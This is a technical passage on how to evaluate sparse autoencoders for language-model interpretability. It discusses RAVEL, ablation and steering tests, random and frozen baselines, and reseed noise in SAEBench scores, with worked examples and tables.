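The cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. If the country changes on 70% of prompts and the other attributes stay the same on 90%, the score is 0.80. A swap that did nothing would still score about 0.5, because its cause score would be near 0 and its isolation score near 1. Copying everything from Tokyo would also score about 0.5, with a cause score near 1 and an isolation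 score near 0.

As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions from the labelled examples. It scored 0.87, so an SAE that scores 0.70 is only about halfway between doing nothing useful and matching the supervised method.

Unlike TPP, RAVEL leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, because Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it back lowered the RAVEL scores, often by about 0.02. The model therefore continues from the SAE's reconstruction of Paris, and a poor reconstruction could disturb attributes that the swap didn't affect.

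A high RAVEL score is good evidence that later layers use the copied latents, since nothing else about the prompt has changed. It shows that these latents can control the answer, but not that the model needs them, which ablation tests directly. If the model stores the country in two places and one of them dominates, copying the dominant one is enough to change the answer.

### Scoring an ablation by the model's output

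The simplest output test is to zero the latents as the model runs and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token, as in the earlier experiments on context neurons. The test must compare text with and without the concept. If the loss rises equally on all text, the ablation has damaged the model in general and provides little evidence about French in particular.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, show how large the general damage can be. They removed concepts from Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 using labelled datasets of concepts such as news topics, emotions and parts of speech. Their scores include an accuracy gap like the one in TPP. They also measured the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 10 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally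 likely tokens.

They compared full zeroing of the most active latents with several gentler methods, including their own, called APP. For each activation value x, APP estimates the probability π that the value came from a text with the target concept, and shrinks it accordingly:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\pi(x))\,x, \qquad \pi(x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)}{\sum_m p(x\mid c_m)}$$

Here c is the target concept and the sum runs over all the concepts in the dataset. Suppose sports and business are the only two topics, and a value of 6 is nine times as common in sports news as in business news. Then π is 0.9, and APP reduces the 6 to 0.6 when removing sports. APP doesn't change values far from the latent's usual range for the target concept.

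The table gives results for a Gemma-2-2B SAE with 65k latents and an L0 of 93.

| Dataset | Full zeroing: accuracy gap | Full zeroing: perplexity increase | APP: accuracy gap | APP: perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.000 | 1.71 | 0.302 | 0.34 |
| AG News topics | 0.602 | 4.76 | 0.601 | 0.23 |
| Emotions | 0.120 | 5.46 | 0.231 | 0.08 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.275 | 3.89 | 0.399 | 0.11 |
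| Named entities | 0.382 | 3.05 | 0.507 | 0.16 |

On news topics, the two methods have almost identical accuracy gaps, but full zeroing increases perplexity about twenty times as much. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy gap would think the methods were equally precise.

Ablating the latents that TPP selects may not do the same damage to the model. Fereidouni and colleagues choose latents by how active they are on the target concept, and some of the most active latents are active on every concept. In a 16k dictionary, about 18% of the 80 most active latents were common to all four parts of speech. Zeroing those would hurt every concept alike, which may explain the gap of zero in the top row. TPP's attribution score filters out such latents. SAEBench doesn't check how much removing TPP's chosen latents harms the running model, though this would be easy to do.

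### Steering

Steering works in the opposite direction. The researcher turns a latent up and checks whether the concept appears in the model's writing. *AxBench* (2025) is the best-known benchmark for this, and its main finding is that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while the researcher steers it towards an unrelated concept, such as baseball. A judge model rates the response from 0 to 2 on each of fluency, following the instruction, and including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked much better than turning up an SAE latent.

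Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give their paper a subtitle that claims the reverse. Their results support something narrower. With their changes, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, which trains small additional weight matrices, but it still fell short of prompting. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
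| Labels | Existing ones from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents | Users' tags on Stack Exchange posts |
| Latents | Taken with their existing labels | Up to 50 of the best matches per forum |
| Steering strength | One value for all latents | Chosen separately for each latent |
| Sparsity | Higher L0 | L0 of about 10 in the main comparison |

Jørgensen and Hansen match tags with latents by treating each latent as a classifier that predicts a tag when the latent is active on more than a set share of a post's tokens. They score the predictions with a version of F1 adjusted for how common each tag is. They then discard rare tags, as well as latents with a low "output score", a measure of how well a latent is likely to steer the model.

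Sparsity probably explains little of the disagreement, since SAEs with a higher L0 steered about as well in Jørgensen and Hansen's tests. Labels seem to matter a lot, because better ones closed most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting on the rating for including the concept. Some latents that looked useless under AxBench may therefore have been steering the model towards something other than what their labels described. Selection also helped, since the chosen latents steered better than random ones even with the old Neuronpedia labels. Both results can be right, because AxBench is the better guide to how a typical latent performs with its published label, while Jørgensen and Hansen show what careful selection can achieve.

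Their most relevant finding is that dropping the output score made only a modest difference. Even when they chose latents purely by how well they detect a tag, those latents still pushed the model's writing towards that tag. This counts against the view that readable latents usually have no effect on the output, although the sample consists of the latents that best matched a tag.

Even successful steering does not show that the model ordinarily uses the latent. Jørgensen and Hansen held the latent at a fixed value between 100 and 575 on every token, whereas a sparse latent is normally zero on most tokens. Later layers may respond to such a strong, constant signal even if the latent has no effect on them at its usual strength. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "*controlled* damage". The judge also adds some noise, since it sometimes gave a concept rating of zero to responses that plainly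 matched the label.

### How output tests go wrong

An ablation can have no effect even though the model normally uses the latents, because later layers can restore the missing information. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from a single layer of BERT and then trained new probes on the layers after it. With no words hidden, removing it from one of the first seven layers left the later probes' accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal, while removing it from later layers left accuracy 17 to 46 points below. The word was still in the stream, so BERT could presumably recompute its part of speech. When the word was hidden, removal from layer 2 left later probes at only 33% to 42% accuracy. A null result is therefore much stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the latents if a new probe on a later layer can't find the concept.

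Information can also move to another token before the ablation, as in the spelling task above. Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced ablation with a probe direction in their feature absorption test. The test can now run at every layer, but its score no longer measures any effect on the model's output. RAVEL has the same weakness, because it swaps latents only at the last token of an entity's name. A low cause score at a late layer may mean that the swap came too late.

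Damage to the model's predictions doesn't by itself show that the model uses the feature. Zeroing latents can produce unfamiliar activations, which may make later layers fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, removing hundreds of random directions ruined BERT's predictions without targeting any property. Instead of zeroing the latents, a researcher can set them to their average values on similar texts without the concept, or copy the values from one such text, as RAVEL does. If the effect then disappears, the zeros probably caused it.

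### From readable to used on one concept

Suppose the concept is French and the site is layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

1. Test whether French is readable. Train an ordinary probe and sparse probes with k = 1, 2 and 5, and score them on texts that played no part in choosing the latents. If the sparse probes fail and the ordinary probe succeeds, the information is there but not in a few latents, and ablating a few is unlikely to remove it.
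2. Test whether it is removable. Rank the latents by attribution, zero them in growing numbers, and record the accuracy of the French probe and of probes for other languages. Then train a new French probe on the changed activations. If the new probe works, the ablation has only defeated the old one.
3. Before running the model onward, write down which behaviour should suffer. For French, the obvious choice is next-token loss on French text, with Spanish and English text for comparison. For a fact about a city, it would be the model's answer to a question about that fact.
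4. Run the model with the latents ablated at every token, adding the reconstruction error back. Suppose the loss rises from 2.50 to 2.90 on French and from 2.60 to 2.61 on English, while ablating equally active latents unrelated to French raises the French loss only to 2.52. Then the model very probably uses the French latents to predict French. Repeat the test with average values in place of zeros.
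5. If nothing happens, look for the concept further on. Train probes on later layers while the ablation is in place, and repeat the ablation at an earlier layer or at several layers together. If the later probes still find French, the result is inconclusive.
6. Try the reverse. On English text, set the latents to the values they usually have on French text, and check whether French words become more likely. An effect here, together with one in step 4, is much stronger evidence than either by itself, because the model both needs the latents and responds to them at normal strength.

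Steps 1 and 2 need only saved activations, so a researcher can run them on hundreds of concepts and reserve the remaining steps for the few where it matters whether the model uses the feature.

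## Controls and baselines that give a score its meaning

A sparse probing accuracy of 0.80 can be impressive or poor. It depends on what a dictionary that had learned nothing would score on the same texts (the floor) and what a method with the labels and the whole activation would score (the ceiling). If S is the score, F the floor and C the ceiling, the dictionary covers this share of the available range:

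$$\frac{S-F}{C-F}$$

SCR already has this form, since its formula includes the biased probe's accuracy and the accuracy of a probe trained on the intended concept. For sparse probing and TPP, the researcher has to supply both reference points.

The choice of floor can change the conclusion drawn from a score. Suppose an ordinary probe reaches 0.95. If the floor is random guessing (0.50), a score of 0.80 covers 67% of the range from the floor to the ordinary probe's score. If the floor is 0.74, about what random dictionaries achieve in the experiments below, the same score covers only 29%.

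### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang made a similar point about ordinary probes in 2019, using control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned labels invented after its training, so high accuracy means that the probe itself can memorise which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

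A sparse probe with five weights can't memorise much, but some of the thousands of candidate latents will fit the training texts by chance. Suppose 16,384 latents are unrelated to the labels, and their values are independent and roughly bell-shaped. The largest difference in means between the two classes will still be about four standard errors. That is enough for a training accuracy of about 74% with 40 training texts, but only 52% or 53% with the 4,000 that SAEBench uses.

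Accuracy on new texts should be 50% in both cases. A researcher can check this by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the ranking. If test accuracy stays clearly above 50%, information about the test texts has probably leaked into the choice of latents.

Shuffling labels text by text is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's, because each text appears only once and the probe has no rule to carry over to the test set. A closer equivalent would group professions arbitrarily, for example nurses, architects and poets against surgeons, teachers and accountants. If a sparse probe detects this arbitrary group almost as well as it detects nurses, its success on nurses is poor evidence of a latent for that profession.

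### Shuffled and random dictionaries

Chanin tested two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The shuffled version keeps the encoder but reassigns the directions among the latents, so each latent is active on the same tokens as before but adds a different latent's direction. The random version has random weights throughout and uses one threshold for all latents. Chanin tuned this threshold until the L0 (124.5) nearly matched the original's (124.7).

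The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs. Both probing tests use k = 5, and TPP and SCR use N = 10. In autointerp, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it.

| Test | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench sparse probing | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
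| sae-probes | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| TPP | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| SCR | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

Shuffling the latents' directions has no effect on sparse probing, which never uses them, but it does affect TPP. In the earlier example of the French contract, the French latent has an activation of 3 and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If we swap its direction with the legal latent's, (0.8, −0.6, 0), its activation is still 3, so a sparse probe still detects French. But deleting the French latent now changes the model's activation from (3.4, 1.2, 0.5) to (1.0, 3.0, 0.5). This removes the evidence for legal language, lowering the legal probe's score from 1.8 to −1.5, and raises the French probe's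 score from 1.4 to 2.0.

The random dictionary's 0.744 is harder to explain. Each random latent is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and if biographies of nurses differ from other biographies on average, most such sums will differ slightly too. The ranking then picks the five that differ most.

Chance alignment with the concept probably isn't enough to explain the score, though. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with a given direction. If activations varied equally in every direction, five such latents would detect a concept with only about 61% accuracy, even if an ordinary probe reached 95%. More likely, activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, and topics and professions differ along some of these. A random projection would then preserve much of the relevant information.

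Chanin considers the drop in TPP well outside reseed noise, the variation between runs on the same SAE. This is clearly true of the drops in SCR and RAVEL, but less clearly of TPP, which fell by 0.042, only about one and a half times the original's standard deviation, with only three runs. The drop is expected from the arithmetic, but a repeat of this check would also benefit from a larger N, because the same SAE scored 0.138 at N = 50 in Chanin's full-size runs, which leaves much more room for a fall.

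On RAVEL, a swap that does nothing should score about 0.5, but both damaged dictionaries score 0.29. RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, so the model continues from a meaningless reconstruction and presumably gets the other attributes wrong as well. The low scores are therefore evidence of broken reconstructions, but only weak evidence of how well the latents separate one attribute from another.

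These numbers are comparable only with each other. To save computing time, Chanin used fewer datasets for sparse probing and SCR, and 200 latents instead of 1,000 for autointerp. The original SAE's SCR is 0.208 in these smaller runs and 0.287 in the full-size runs. Its sae-probes score also differs (0.881 versus 0.806), although Chanin doesn't mention sae-probes when describing the smaller configuration.

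### Training one half of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues report that random baselines match trained SAEs on sparse probing, which seems to contradict the gap of 11 points in Chanin's table. However, their baselines are only partly random. They trained each one on 500 million tokens, as they did the ordinary SAEs, but restricted one part of it:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns normally.
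- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns normally.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random. Only the activation threshold and the directions are learned.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

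| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The comparison of 0.69 with 0.72 in the paper's abstract uses the Frozen Decoder baseline, which has a trained encoder. Sparse probing depends only on the encoder, so the baseline's score shows that an encoder can learn good detectors while the decoder directions stay random, not how well a dictionary that learned nothing would score.

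For sparse probing, the Frozen Encoder is the more relevant baseline. At k = 5 it scores 0.118 below the fully trained SAE, and Chanin's random dictionary scores 0.114 below the original. The two studies used different SAEs and different sets of tasks, so the close agreement is partly luck, but their results don't conflict.

Even at k = 1, it is too strong to say that the baselines match the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons, which covered two architectures, three sites and five versions of the baselines. The other nine could easily include real differences that were too small to detect with three seeds per SAE.

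Some of the ties between fully trained and frozen SAEs look real. For JumpReLU SAEs at k = 1, the fully trained version scores 0.704 and a Frozen Decoder version scores 0.702. At k = 5, the fully trained version scores 0.843 and the best frozen one scores 0.790. Feature splitting may explain the tie at k = 1, because it puts a probe with a single latent at a disadvantage. Training may therefore help least at k = 1, which is also the easiest setting to interpret.

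The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the fully trained SAE on RAVEL, but this is less damaging to the SAE than it sounds, because the Soft-Frozen Decoder still has room to learn a great deal. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues argue that these directions can align with real features only by chance, and calculate that the probability of a random direction starting within 0.8 of a given feature is practically zero. But a direction can be useful without being that close to a feature. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction orthogonal to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even under the strictest limit tested, 0.95, this second cosine can reach 0.31. The best of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.09.

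The fully frozen versions do worse on RAVEL, where the Frozen Decoder scores 0.554 and the Frozen Encoder 0.641. If doing nothing scores about 0.5, the Frozen Decoder achieves roughly a quarter of the fully trained SAE's improvement over that baseline, and the Frozen Encoder almost two thirds. The Frozen Encoder's result is more surprising, and it supports the paper's main argument that a good score doesn't prove the features are meaningful.

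Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that new SAE designs should have to beat the frozen baselines by a wide margin, which seems right. TPP would be a natural addition to their four evaluations, because a Frozen Decoder's latents detect concepts fairly well, but its directions are random, so deleting a few latents should do little to remove those concepts.

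### SAEs trained on an untrained model

Another control randomises the language model and trains the SAE as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random ones. Some had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, with or without the trained embeddings.

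Autointerp scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially large ones. In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared, and autointerp scores fell to about chance. Without this change, an untrained transformer still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for an individual word, and such a latent is very easy to describe.

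Heap and colleagues found signs of this in how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. Latents in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few.

Karvonen and colleagues followed up with SAEBench, using SAEs with 16k latents at layer 10 of Pythia-1B. On sparse probing and SCR, SAEs from the trained model did much better than SAEs from the untrained one, which did about as well as, or worse than, raw residual-stream values. The trained model's SAEs were only slightly better on autointerp. They suggest that their version of autointerp, which asks about whole texts rather than marked tokens, may partly explain why they found any difference. This seems doubtful, because Heap and colleagues report similar results with both versions.

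An ordinary probe reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, so most of what these tasks require is available from the words without any learned processing. For example, a biography that mentions patients, wards and nursing school is easy to classify from those words alone. Relying on such tasks is a serious limitation if the goal is to find abstract concepts. The information in the words may also explain why random projections do so well.

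TPP gave the opposite ranking, with higher scores for SAEs from the untrained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the untrained model start from a lower accuracy. The warning is fair, but a lower starting point also leaves less accuracy to lose, so it doesn't by itself explain a higher score. The untrained model's probes may classify many texts by a narrow margin, so that deleting a few latents changes the answer. Its latents for single words may also be unusually easy to delete without affecting the probes for other professions. In either case, a high TPP score can't establish that the model has learned a concept.

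### Baselines without an SAE

The simplest alternative to an SAE is to let the sparse probe choose from the residual stream's own coordinates. This baseline reached 65% accuracy, and every SAE that Karvonen and colleagues tested at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B did significantly better. The Frozen Encoder scored 63.8% at k = 1, so its 73,728 random latents were no better than the 2,304 raw coordinates. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary can inflate sparse probing scores on its own because some latents will match a concept by chance. This comparison suggests the effect is small, although the Frozen Encoder also discards information by setting most of its latents to zero.

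Principal component analysis (PCA) is a stronger baseline. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA to 200 million activations and treated each component as a latent. PCA reconstructs activations perfectly, but nearly all its components are active on every token, so its L0 is about 2,304. On sparse probing, the SAEs' advantage over PCA grew substantially between k = 1 and k = 5. Comparing an SAE with PCA only at k = 1 could therefore make the SAE look less useful than it is.

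PCA also works as a baseline for TPP. Because the baseline subtracts the average activation first, setting a PCA component to zero returns it to its average value, whereas setting an SAE latent to zero switches it off.

#### Signs of the raw coordinates

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, go further and use only the sign of each coordinate. They run every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and record whether each coordinate is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they take 50 example tokens and score coordinate d as

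$$s_d=\frac{1+\lvert p_d^{+}-p_d^{-}\rvert}{2}$$

where p⁺ is the share of example tokens for which the coordinate is positive, and p⁻ is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. They keep the coordinates that score at least 0.75. A token's score for the concept is then the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign.

On Gemma 3 4B, the best single coordinate for each concept scored 0.877 on average over 175 concepts. A coordinate unrelated to a concept should score close to 0.5, but the best of thousands will score higher by chance. To set a floor, Nalagatla and colleagues repeated the search with 100 random sets of 50 tokens and took the 95th percentile of the best scores, which was 0.631. Without this control, a reader could mistake a score of 0.62 for evidence of a weak "animal" coordinate.

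Combining coordinates separated the concepts almost perfectly on isolated tokens, with an average AUC of 0.999 on Gemma 3 4B. In running text, the average AUC was between 0.82 and 0.96 across four models. These scores are high for a method with no training, but its features use many more coordinates than a sparse probe does. In the dictionary that the method builds for Gemma 3 4B without labels, a typical feature uses about 44 coordinates at the tested layer.

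Flipping the signs of a concept's coordinates lowered the model's preference for words related to the concept only after about 200 to 500 flips. Flipping random coordinates, or coordinates from a different feature, had no such effect. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs the same kind of control. Deleting N random latents with activity similar to that of the selected ones shows how much damage comes from deleting any N latents.

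#### The first principal component

Explained variance also needs a baseline. Language models often put huge values into a few coordinates on a few tokens, especially the first token of a text, and these massive activations push much of the variance into the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that, at the middle layer, this component accounted for 97% of the variance in GPT-2, 93% in Pythia-160M and 78% in Gemma-2-2B. A dictionary containing only that direction would explain the same share.

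If an SAE reconstructs this component almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is larger than the reported unexplained share by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

where w₁ is the component's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor was about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

The component's share can depend heavily on which tokens are included. Leaving out the first position reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding special tokens, as SAEBench does, should therefore help in models like Llama.

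Delisle and Tan also used random latents as a baseline. They ranked latents by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions, then looked for similar directions in an SAE trained from another random seed. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match. Among 50 latents chosen at random, only about 27 had no match, so the top-50 result doesn't show that nearly all SAE latents are artifacts of training. The missing matches were concentrated in latents that jointly reconstruct the first component. In Gemma-2-2B, where this component is less dominant, 87% of the top 50 had a match.

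TPP should be less vulnerable to this problem than ranking latents by damage to the model. A latent that responds to the first token of every text is about equally active on every class, so its attribution score would be close to zero even if the model depended on it heavily.

### Finding the ceiling

The natural ceiling for a sparse probe's score is the score of an ordinary probe trained on the same texts. If the ordinary probe scores only 0.75, a sparse probe that scores 0.72 does nearly as well as a linear classifier can.

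TPP's ceiling is less obvious, because removing one concept may unavoidably affect another. One option is to remove the target probe's own direction:

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Here w is the probe's weight vector. After this change, the probe's score on every text equals its bias, so it gives every text the same label and its accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%. Any harm to the other probes comes from overlap between their weights and w.

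In the French contract example, this changes the activation to (2.24, −1.12, 0.5). The French probe's score falls from 1.4 to −1.5, and the legal probe's stays at 1.8. Deleting the French latent had reduced the legal probe's score to 1.2, so that side effect was avoidable. If removing the probe's direction also makes the other probes less accurate, the probes or the classes themselves overlap, and a low TPP score would be weak evidence against the dictionary. Like TPP, this ceiling applies only to the existing probe.

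### Which controls to run

| Control | Test | What it helps rule out | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the ranking | Sparse probing | Leaks from the test texts | Test accuracy clearly above 50% |
| Use arbitrary groups of classes | Sparse probing | Success on any category, meaningful or not | Accuracy close to that for the real concept |
| Random dictionary with the same width and L0 | Both | Information that any projection would preserve | The trained SAE is barely better |
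| Shuffle the directions | TPP | A score that ignores the directions | TPP hardly changes |
| Shuffle the directions | Sparse probing | Errors in the code | Accuracy changes by more than reseed noise |
| Freeze the encoder or the directions during training | Both | Credit for a part that needed no learning | The frozen SAE does as well |
| Train an SAE on an untrained model | Sparse probing | Concepts that are obvious from individual words | Both models' SAEs score about the same |
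| Raw coordinates or principal components | Both | An SAE that adds nothing to simpler methods | The simpler method does as well with the same k or N |
| Delete random latents with similar activity | TPP | Damage from deleting any N latents | A similar gap between target and other probes |
| First principal component alone | Explained variance | A score that reflects one dominant direction | It explains almost as much as the SAE |
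| Ordinary probe | Sparse probing | A concept that no linear probe can detect at this layer | The ordinary probe also does badly |
| Remove the target probe's direction | TPP | Side effects that no dictionary could avoid | The other probes also lose accuracy |

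## When a difference in scores can be trusted

Two dictionaries can both score well above a random one and still differ from each other only by chance. Chanin's audit of SAEBench, from May 2026, tries to establish which differences are real. It covers sparse probing, sae-probes, TPP, SCR, autointerp and RAVEL. Chanin reran each evaluation on an unchanged SAE, followed the scores while SAEs trained, and compared the scores with the truth on synthetic activations whose features he knew. He concludes that nobody should use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs, and that sae-probes is the most reliable of the six. Chanin is also a co-author of the SAEBench paper.

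### Rerunning a test on the same SAE

Karvonen and colleagues required every metric in SAEBench to be "deterministic and reproducible". Fixing the random seed makes a score repeatable, but another seed can change which texts are sampled or how the probes are trained, and the resulting score is just as valid. Chanin ran each evaluation with five seeds on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He did not reuse saved activations, so that the runs were independent.

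| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
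| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

(Chanin gives no minimum difference for TPP at N = 10 and 20. The values here apply his formula to the rounded standard deviations.)

The last column is for a researcher who evaluates two SAEs once each. If the SAEs are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the scores has a variance of σ² + σ² and a standard deviation of √2 σ. With σ known exactly, 95% of such differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 σ, or 2.77σ. But five runs give only an estimate, s, and the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. Chanin therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

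$$|\Delta|^{*}=2.776\times\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

For TPP at N = 50, s is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083, so a gap of 0.05 between two SAEs is too small to distinguish from noise. For sae-probes at k = 5, the threshold is 0.008, so a gap of 0.012 is probably real, even though it is about a quarter as large.

At N = 10 and N = 20, the TPP threshold is larger than the score, so one run each wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish this SAE from one with a true score of zero.

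Chanin also divides each standard deviation by the mean, which gives 0.3% for sparse probing at k = 5 and 23% for TPP at N = 50. This makes sparse probing look steadier than it is, because a trained SAE beat a random dictionary by only 0.114 at k = 5, and the standard deviation of 0.003 is about 3% of that lead. A random dictionary scores close to zero on TPP, so the 23% needs little correction. Sparse probing is still much steadier, but TPP's relative variation is about 8 times as large rather than about 80 times.

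### Averaging several runs

Averaging reduces the noise. With S runs of each SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^{*}_{S}=t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom and s is estimated from the runs themselves. For three runs this is 2.776 × 0.816 × s, or about 2.3 s. For five it is 2.306 × 0.632 × s, or about 1.5 s. Chanin's text gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s instead, which are the values one gets by leaving out the √2, so they are almost certainly a slip. The slip matters in practice. With three runs and an s of 0.021, the formula requires a gap of 0.048, whereas the printed multiplier would accept 0.034.

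Two runs of each SAE are not enough by themselves. Four runs in total give a poor estimate of the noise, so the formula sets the threshold at 4.3 s, which is higher than the threshold for single runs with an s taken from elsewhere.

The formula applies to the earlier comparisons of public SAEs because they used averages of five runs. The two Gemma-2-2B SAEs, with 16k and 65k latents, scored 0.756 and 0.722 on sparse probing at k = 1. Their combined standard deviation is about 0.007, which gives a threshold of 0.010, so the gap of 0.034 is well above the threshold. On TPP at N = 10 they scored 0.037 and 0.025, a gap of 0.012, which is below the threshold of 0.019. Detecting a gap that small would take about ten runs of each SAE. Chanin estimates that a TPP run takes 20 to 40 minutes on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, so the comparison could take 7 to 13 hours.

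Chanin says the standard deviations vary by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, so he suggests using the thresholds as a rule of thumb for other SAEs. This is true of many scores, but others vary much more. For TPP at N = 20, his full tables give a standard deviation of 0.021 for the 16k Gemma SAE and 0.001 for GPT-2 small. For SCR at N = 500, they give 0.060 for GPT-2 small and 0.007 for Llama-3.1-8B. Estimates from five runs are rough, but that doesn't explain differences this large. Anyone whose conclusion depends on a difference in TPP or SCR scores should measure the noise on their own SAEs.

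### Scores during training

Reseed noise concerns one fixed SAE. Anyone claiming that one way of training SAEs is better than another must also allow for randomness in training, and is assuming that a better SAE gets a better score. To check that assumption, Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with L0s of 50 and 100. He evaluated 28 snapshots of each and fitted a straight line to the scores, leaving out the first 100 million tokens.

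The table gives the change in TPP per billion tokens of training.

| SAE | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, L0 of 50 | +0.039 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, L0 of 100 | +0.016 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, L0 of 50 | +0.037 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, L0 of 100 | +0.019 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.029 | −0.046 |

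TPP rose in all four SAEs at N = 10 and below, but fell in all four at N = 50 and above. SCR fell at every N for both BatchTopK SAEs, and at N = 50 and above for the Matryoshka SAEs. Meanwhile, reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and the overall RAVEL score all improved.

The declines at N = 500 show that further training lowers the score of a partly trained SAE, which is already a problem for a measure of quality. Chanin says they also imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but his analysis doesn't support this because it excludes the untrained snapshots.

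The TPP score could fall because the SAE has improved. A better SAE may need fewer latents for each concept, so more of the N deletions would mostly damage the other probes. If training moves a concept from 300 latents into 30, then with N = 500 the number of unnecessary deletions rises from 200 to 470. Plotting the target probe's drop and the other probes' drop separately over training would test this explanation. If it is right, the target drop should hold steady or rise as the other drop grows.

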